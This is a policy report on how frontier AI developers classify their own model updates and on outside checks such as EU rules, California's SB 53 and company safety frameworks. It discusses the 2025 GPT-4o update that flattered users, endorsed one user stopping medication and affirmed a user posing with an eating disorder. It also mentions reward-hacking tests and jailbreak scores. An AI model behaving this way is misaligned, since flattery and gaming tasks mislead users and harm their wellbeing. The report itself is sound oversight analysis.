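# External checks on how frontier AI developers classify their own model updates

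## What is a developer deciding when it classifies a model update?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and keep changing them after release. They retrain the models, rewrite their standing instructions, connect them to new tools and adjust the filters around them. Any such change to a deployed model or its surroundings is a model update. Before an update ships, someone has to classify it by deciding whether the safety evidence gathered for an earlier version still holds or whether the changed system needs a new full risk assessment. Usually the developer classifies its own update (self-classification), which raises the question of how an outsider could check the result.

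### From a round of training to a decision

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared a new version of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a base model already trained on a large body of data and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. For the April version OpenAI combined several candidate improvements, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update was routine for the company, which had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

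OpenAI reviews such a candidate with safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, a trial with a small number of users, and evaluation sets for mathematics, coding and chat. It searches for severe-harm capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, only in "potentially frontier models", and it limits red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to those models and risky new products. So someone has to decide whether a candidate qualifies for these heavier checks. OpenAI expected this one to be a "fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance. Some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the user trial looked good and the company went ahead. Three days after the rollout, it began to withdraw the update because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger.

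Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) records a similar decision about Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Claude Opus 4. Under the company's policy at the time, a model needed comprehensive safety evaluations if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had them. A model met that standard if its gain on automated tests was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work had accumulated. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition and concluded that it did not require new evaluations.

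Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests anyway. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for its predecessor, and in simulated conversations it cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often. It did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, where a model uses a trick to satisfy the letter of a task. The results broadly support the classification, but Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided the classification itself, and it has since rewritten the policy.

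### The kinds of update

New weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, can bring the largest changes, including new abilities. Version numbers are a poor guide to how many abilities a new set of weights adds. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, according to Anthropic figures reported by TechSpot (2026). The commentator thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, nominally a point release, was OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

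Post-training also alters the weights, often to change how a model behaves more than what it can do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a system's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities, and hence its risk, change. Classification is also harder when a developer combines several adjustments. In the GPT-4o case, each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they may have led the model to flatter users.

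A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Changing it takes hours at most and leaves the model's weights alone, but it can still affect how the model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai service improved the handling of harmful requests. Deleting or loosening those instructions would presumably remove some of that protection.

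Tools change what a model can do. For example, a model that could only describe an intrusion can attempt one once it has a command line. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) extends this point to retained memory and workflows, which can alter behaviour while the weights stay fixed. It concludes that developers should evaluate the exact configuration they will deploy.

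Inference compute is the computing power that a model may use to answer a question, for instance by reasoning for longer or by drafting many solutions and choosing the best. Pacchiardi and colleagues list the latter among the techniques that can raise performance on some tasks without changing the model. A model that fails a dangerous task in one attempt may therefore succeed with more inference compute, and an assessment at the lower setting would have missed this.

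Safeguards are the classifiers, access rules and refusals meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. The same weights can pose very different risks under different safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public with extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users with some of those blocks relaxed. A developer can also change safeguards without changing the version number. A changelog to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic altered some of the safeguards after publishing the card, then corrected the card to match.

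Some changes are harmless by construction. Pacchiardi and colleagues name a new file format, different chips and faster algorithms, provided that the outputs stay identical. Beyond those cases they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Small steps also add up. One of their proposed measures scores two versions on *n* capabilities and sums the absolute differences:

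d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

If successive updates keep moving each capability in the same direction, the distances add up. Five 2-point updates would then put a model 10 points from its reference version, the last version to have had a full assessment. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one could call all five updates minor. The six-month clause in Anthropic's old policy was a rough guard against this.

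### What a reassessment involves

A reassessment is a new full risk assessment, with dangerous-capability evaluations and a new judgement that the risk is acceptable. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, gives an idea of the work involved. Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Fifty-seven people supplied the human baseline for an RNA design task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how far the model could automate AI research. For parts of this work, Anthropic used a version without the usual refusals, which would have hidden what the model could do.

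Anthropic then judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It also reserves the right to omit the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials (experiments on how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task), for models that do not push the frontier. The assessment therefore includes a smaller classification, of whether the model pushes the frontier.

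When a developer skips all this for an update, it relies on a comparison with earlier versions. The typical argument, as described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is that earlier versions were safe in use and the new one equals or beats them on safety benchmarks, so the new one is safe too. The paper classifies this as inductive reasoning, whose strength depends on how well the tests represent real use. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o did well on its tests, but none of them measured flattery.

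The developer's choice between the two routes is partly about time. "A six-week delay is very substantial," Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He was discussing a postponed training run for a new model, so the remark shows how much weeks matter in this market, not how long a reassessment takes. Days after the company's stock market debut, he described "costly delays" from holding models back, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors showed no obvious concern. The shares were up about 8% that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though one morning's price is weak evidence. An outside assessment can delay sales more directly. In summer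 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Publishing documentation takes work. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon was 14 pages long and its safety and security report was 217, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Published results can also embarrass a developer. OpenAI released a safety addendum when it revised GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) led with the addendum's finding that answers had become shorter and less flattering but contained more factual errors.

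### Two ways to be wrong

Under-classification means treating an update as minor when it should have had a reassessment. Most of the harm falls on people outside the firm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time of the flattery episode, and one of them wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had endorsed a decision to stop taking a medicine. If an update makes a model more useful to attackers, the victims may never have used the product. The developer bears only a share of the harm, through a rollback and a damaged reputation, and only if the fault becomes known.

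Over-classification is the opposite error, in which an update goes through a reassessment it doesn't need. This takes up the developer's staff time and delays the release by weeks, so users wait longer for improvements. Scarce specialists spend days on a change to the model's tone when they could be testing a more dangerous model. If the update repairs a safety fault, everyone stays exposed to that fault until the release.

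Both definitions depend on what a reassessment is for. OpenAI, for example, kept the revised GPT-6 Luna in the same risk categories, "High" for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, with the same safeguards. But the model's factual error rate rose on all six of the company's metrics, and its score on a mental-health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about one point. These figures might give someone worried about medical advice a reason to call for a reassessment, but they give no such reason to someone worried about bioweapons.

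### Should the developer decide?

There are good reasons to leave this decision with the developer. The developer knows which data and reward signals went into an update and has seen every internal test. It also makes changes all the time, so an outside body that had to approve each one would soon have a backlog, as it would at nuclear plants. Speed matters most when something has gone wrong. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o rollout, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version. Both steps were model updates, and requiring approval for every update would have prolonged the harm. Developers also sometimes make decisions that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in a higher risk category for self-improvement, and Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 when its policy did not require it to.

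The objection is that the developer decides whether a reassessment is due and also pays for it. Let *p* be the chance that an update has a serious fault that a reassessment would catch, *H* the harm if it ships, and *R* the cost of the reassessment, including delay. Society gains from a reassessment when pH > R. A developer that bears only a fraction *f* of the harm has a financial reason to reassess only when pfH > R. If, using invented figures, *R* is $2 million, *H* is $1 billion and *f* is one tenth, a reassessment would benefit society once *p* passed 0.2%, but the developer only once *p* passed 2%. Between those values, a developer would under-classify the update even if it estimated the risk honestly. The gap narrows if liability or reputation raises *f*, and to the extent that users share the cost of delay, because society's *R* is then larger than the developer's.

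Vague criteria give developers more room for such choices. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it promised to re-evaluate before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" without giving specifics. The argument that developers should classify their own updates because they know them best is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company relied on the favourable user trial instead. Developers can also share their knowledge with outside assessors. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much testing still happens inside the companies, but Anthropic had agreed the month before to an independent assessment by METR. On balance, the case for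 letting developers make the first decision on a routine or urgent change is strong, but the case for excluding outside review is much weaker.

### Five checks and three design choices

In a sampling audit, an outsider re-examines a sample of entries from the developer's change log, which records each update, its classification and the reasons for that classification. Advance notification requires the developer to tell a regulator about an update before releasing it, with or without a waiting period. A change envelope is a set of changes, with tests and limits, that a regulator approves in advance, so updates within it need no new approval. A third-party reviewer is a body other than the developer or regulator that makes or confirms the classification. Published thresholds base the classification on a number, such as the compute spent on an update or the capability delta, which is the measured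 difference in capability between the updated model and its reference version.

These checks differ in who classifies an update first. Audits, notification and envelopes leave the first decision with the developer, who in the case of an envelope judges whether the update fits inside it. A third-party reviewer can make the first decision instead. A threshold still leaves some discretion, because someone has to take the measurement, usually the developer.

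Who can overrule the first decision is a separate matter. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could object to the launch but could not stop it. The company has since promised to let such concerns block a release. At Anthropic, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report in certain cases, and an independent third party reviews it in others. Those provisions apply to periodic risk reports rather than individual updates. An outside body may also have access to the evidence without the power to halt a release.

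The last choice is whether to check the update before or after release. Checking before release can prevent harm, but it delays good updates as well as bad ones. Checking afterwards causes no delay and can draw on real use, but it suits only faults that appear quickly and that the developer can reverse. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o. If the faulty update had made ChatGPT willing to explain how to make a weapon, the rollback would not have removed the answers that users had already saved.

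## How much do current laws and company policies leave to the developer?

The European Union has the most detailed public rule on when a model update needs a reassessment. It is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the chapter's drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. These companies report to the European Commission's AI Office.

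### The European rule for updates

Before putting a model on the market, a developer carries out a full risk assessment and writes a Model Report. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the developer must reassess the model and update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been materially undermined.

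The test therefore concerns the argument for the model's safety and only indirectly the size of the change. If a developer released a model partly because it had failed to complete a long cyberattack, extra inference compute could undermine that argument without any change to the weights. The Code's examples of reasonable grounds include material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances (what the model has access to), which it says can result from post-training, new tools or more inference compute. An old assessment can also lapse when the developer has changed nothing, because the Code's other examples are a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the original results.

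These examples do not explicitly include loosened safeguards, but the list is not exhaustive. Removing a filter would undermine the justification if it relied on that filter.

For a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the reassessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for reassessment. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which keeps the work proportionate for a modest update, but it also decides which earlier results still apply.

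A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, whether or not it sees grounds for one. This offers some protection against a series of small updates that each looked immaterial. The developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified. The exception for an imminent successor depends on a forecast release date, which can slip.

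The Code requires lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that the developer sets and justifies in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages severe risks. The developer may define these points by time, training compute, inference compute or the model's access to tools, among other things. Measure 7.6 depends on what the developer has reason to believe, so a developer that looks for fewer problems will tend to find fewer grounds for a reassessment. If the Code had applied to the flattering GPT-4o, and flattery had counted as a source of harmful manipulation, the testers' unease alone might not have amounted to "reasonable grounds". A bad score on a flattery test would have made the case much clearer.

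### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code offers a lighter route for a model that is no more dangerous than one already accepted. The developer first chooses a "safe reference model", which can be either a model that has completed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has, or a model that was on the market before the Code was published. In either case, the developer must know the model well (the Code assumes this for a developer's own models) and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

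The allowance for older models probably matters little at the frontier, because a new flagship would score well above OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chapter's chairs named as the most advanced models on the market at the time. The allowance still looks generous, since older models may never have had an assessment of the kind the Code requires.

The developer then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The Code specifies four that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model is similarly safe or safer with regard to one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

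1. The developer foresees no materially different scenario in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

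The benchmark condition has some give in it. A developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it brings no material increase in risk. If *s* is the updated model's score on a benchmark, *r* the reference model's score and *m* the margin of error, the rule is

s ≤ r + m

unless the excess is minor and harmless. The Code gives no figure for *m* or for a minor increase. It does tell developers to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

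Two developers could treat measurement error in opposite ways, and both could defend their reading of the text. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a virology test and the updated model scores 62, with a margin of error of 3 points on the second score. One developer might treat the scores as equal because the difference lies within the margin of error. A more cautious developer might reason that the true score could be 65, and decline to use the exemption if a model at 65 would give an attacker noticeably more help.

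"Similarly safe or safer" status removes several outside checks. For the risk in question, the developer no longer has to involve independent external evaluators in the assessment or give them free access to the model after release. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report, and if the status covers every identified risk, it no longer has to provide six-monthly updates. The AI Office still receives a Model Report.

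The reason for this is sensible. Specialists should not have to spend time on a cheaper, weaker version of a model they have already examined, and the Code explicitly tries to avoid duplicate assessments. But the developer decides first whether the two models are similar, and if it decides they are, that decision removes the external evaluators who would be best placed to find a mistake. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

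It is also unclear whether a model that used these exemptions can serve as the next reference model. A reference model must have "completed" the full assessment, and an assessment with some parts left out may or may not count. If such a model qualifies, minor increases could accumulate from one reference model to the next, as in the earlier example of five 2-point updates. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that developers compare each update with the last model assessed without exemptions.

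### What the AI Office can contest

A developer that claims similarly safe or safer status must explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria. The Code also entitles the AI Office to all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request. If no external evaluator took part, the developer must explain why. The report describes the techniques the developer plans to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A competent regulator could use this material to spot a benchmark that was too easy or a test in which the model refused the tasks.

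But the material may arrive after the update has reached users. A developer has five business days to hand over an updated report after approving it internally. It can take up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim version with the justification. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to finish its reassessment before release, but the Code sets aside no time for the AI Office to read the result first.

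An update that the developer considers immaterial is even harder to contest, because the developer doesn't have to file anything when it releases the update. It must keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and provide them if the AI Office asks, but the AI Office first needs a reason to ask. The next six-monthly report should describe the versions then on the market, unless an exception applies. The AI Office therefore learns less about updates that may be under-classified than about those the developer already considers important.

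Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with the information it gets. The chairs supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute prints with the chapter. They also called on the Commission to change its recruitment rules "urgently".

### "Substantially modified" in US state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties appear in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report includes the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer, one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous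 year, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement.

Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the law's definitions. They cover "deploy", "catastrophic risk" and "model weight", but not "substantially modified". They count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a frontier model. This helps determine whether the law applies to a model, but not whether a given update to that model is substantial.

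California lets frontier developers decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. The section reproduced by Public.Law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so the developer both writes the test and applies it. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) also treats this as something for the framework to define. The assessments that the developer summarises are likewise those "conducted pursuant to" its own framework, so the law requires it to disclose a reassessment but does not prescribe the contents of that reassessment. Frontier developers below the revenue limit must publish the basic report but not a framework, so they can decide what counts as substantial without publishing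 any criterion.

The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A promise to publish a new report whenever a cyber benchmark rose by 5 points would be much easier to enforce than a promise to report "significant changes", so the law gives developers a reason to keep their criteria vague. A developer can also change its criteria, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material modification.

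Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic means of verifying compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but its objection fits the law's text on updates. Developers publish reports on substantial modifications and send the state summaries about the internal use of their models, but Section 22757.12 does not require them to send a list of the updates they considered minor.

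California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommends changes to the legislature, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The review does not cover the term "substantially modified". An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with the annual review, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

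The lack of a definition is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. A fixed definition might also become outdated. One that mentioned only retraining, for example, would miss risks from tools and inference compute. The report lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The state could ask each developer for a precise criterion without writing a single definition for all of them.

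New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same phrase. According to the National Law Review's guide of November 2026, frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a "new or substantially modified" model. The guide gives the compute threshold, revenue limit and filing deadlines, but no test for a substantial modification. It advises companies to keep their evaluations, approvals and risk decisions as evidence, which would help an investigator reconstruct how a company had classified an update. DIGIT, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, implements the Act and seems the natural body to define a substantial modification. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, modelled on California's, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois law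 adds annual outside audits, which a later section examines.

Suppose a developer gives an existing model access to a command line and doubles its inference compute. The European Code lists both changes as examples of possible grounds for a reassessment, so if the AI Office asked, the developer would have to explain why they were immaterial. In California, the outcome depends on the developer's own framework, which might count a model as modified only if its weights change.

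### What the companies' own policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary, but SB 53 now makes a large developer's framework a legal commitment, and the framework's wording determines much of what the developer has to do about a model update.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's Californian framework and the public summary of its European one. Its trigger is a change of risk tier. Before deployment, a model covered by the framework goes through scalable evaluations. Performance levels fixed in advance indicate whether the model may have reached a new tier. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as expert red teaming or third-party evaluations, and reaches a "holistic judgment".

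The tiers are broad enough that an update could make a model considerably more useful to attackers and still leave it in Tier 2 for cyber offence. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. If an update left the model in Tier 2, OpenAI would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable with the safeguards in place, but the update would not have crossed a fixed threshold.

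Some of the framework's provisions work against under-classification. OpenAI considers a single round of capability testing a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification may fail, as the European Code requires. An outsider with that record could compare each update with the listed conditions, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether a change is "material".

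Laws and company policies cover changes in a model's behaviour less well than changes in its capabilities. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after deployment may address the risk better than evaluations beforehand. An update that made a model more manipulative but not more capable might therefore meet no firm trigger before release. The update that made GPT-4o flattering was a mild example.

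Anthropic has moved away from the effective-compute trigger that it applied to Claude Opus 4.1. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is organised around periodic Risk Reports. These set out the risks and the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. When Anthropic updates a model, it is therefore the first to judge whether the latest Risk Report still covers it.

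The conditions for outside review of these reports are narrow. According to GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, Anthropic commits to it when a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company deems the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic's view of its own report therefore helps determine whether an outsider reviews it. Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on a different condition, that the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger Anthropic's model adds when other models already exist.

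Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds, and one of them has become harder to check. The threshold for AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that a later version refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Under the older wording, an outsider could at least have asked whether an updated model doubled the pace of research, but the newer wording gives no multiple or baseline period.

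### How often the policies themselves change

DeepMind's lost figure is one of several hundred changes in Zhu's study, which measures how much of a framework's revision a reader can learn from the developer's own account. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

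For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of it. He called a change "announced" if the account identified it and its direction, "partially announced" if the account named only the commitment or its general class, and "silent" if the account did not identify it at all. This yields two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

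lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. Across the eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which developers had announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, was therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which does not, was 30%. DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 had the lowest strict rate, at 48%, and Microsoft's had the highest, at 86%.

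Developers were also less open about loosening their commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakened, removed or relocated commitments went without a full announcement, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) went in the weaker direction. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments, and including these lowers the share to just under half.

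The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. When two further Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on the three announcement categories fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They agreed with him on 94% of the sample about whether an account had pointed to a change at all, so the lenient rate is more reliable. Counting by framework section instead of by single commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. Zhu also makes no claim about motive, and changelog writers may simply describe what they consider most important.

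The category most relevant to model updates is triggers and thresholds, which had 69 material changes. An outsider who checks a classification against the current framework will treat any loosened trigger as the standard, unless someone has kept the old text and compared the two. Version numbers do not always reveal a change, because developers replaced nine files under the same label or at the same web address, two of them with material changes.

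The law does little to expose such changes. California requires a justification for a material modification of a framework, and the European Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A general statement about making requirements more flexible might satisfy either duty. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. That is too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction.

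A marked-up copy of the old text, or redline, would also show every change, though readers would have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions. In the one that Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not fully announce two of them. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. The company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of the Californian law, has an itemised changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

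## Where have developers' classifications been disputed or proved wrong?

At least four of OpenAI's classifications have drawn public objections or proved wrong since April 2025. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the issue was whether a change was major enough to need more extensive safety work. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the company's own rule required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In July, they disagreed about which risk tier an internal model had reached. These disagreements need different remedies. For example, a better test can show that a model belongs in a higher tier, but not what an ambiguous sentence in a policy means.

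These cases don't show how often developers misclassify updates, because they are only the ones that became public. OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update, but other GPT-4o updates may have had faults that no user noticed. Users can notice flattery in ordinary conversation, but not a small gain in a model's ability to help with a pathogen. Unnecessary caution is even harder to spot, since few people complain about a test that a developer didn't need to run. All four cases involve OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that it classifies updates worse than its rivals do. Much of what critics know comes from documents that OpenAI chose to publish, and a more secretive developer would give them less to work with.

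### Whether the change was major

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. OpenAI's tests and user trial seemed to confirm that the effect would be subtle.

OpenAI later explained why this evidence did not reveal the flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Its research on emotional reliance on chatbots was not yet part of the launch process. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for it, and some testers worried more about the model's tone and style.

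The user trial was also a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. If people sometimes reward agreeable answers, as the company now believes, a model that had learned to flatter could also do well in the trial.

Some testers had doubts about the ChatGPT update before its launch, and users complained after it. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." OpenAI first said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). After withdrawing the update, the company called the launch "the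 wrong call", promised to add tests for flattery and concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

This is the clearest error of the four because the developer admitted it. But a stricter classification might not have prevented it, since OpenAI's heavier checks for frontier models tested for severe harms, and the update could have passed all of them. Outside red teamers might have noticed the flattery, but only if they had held ordinary conversations with the model. The case is at least as strong an argument for broader tests as for more frequent reassessment.

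GPT-4.1, released in the spring of 2025, was a new model with a new version number. According to OpenAI, paid graders preferred the websites it built to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. The company nevertheless decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and released it without a system card, the public account of safety testing that accompanies its big launches. Critics accused OpenAI of allowing too little time for safety work.

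Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the company's classification in a post quoted by Windows Central. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence. He called the safety considerations "substantial" but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI kept its classification and made GPT-4.1 available to paying ChatGPT users in May.

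The comparison with o3 is partly persuasive, because a weaker model gives little extra help to attackers who can already use a more capable one, provided its safeguards are about as good. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini, as VentureBeat reported. It did much better, at 0.96, on jailbreak prompts collected from people. These scores show that a comparison of intelligence alone was an incomplete reason for skipping a full risk assessment, though they don't prove that GPT-4.1 needed one.

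### What the developer's own rule means

GPT-5.3-Codex combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the broader reasoning of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, much like a Tier 2 model in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI will not release a High model without safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system of risk tiers.

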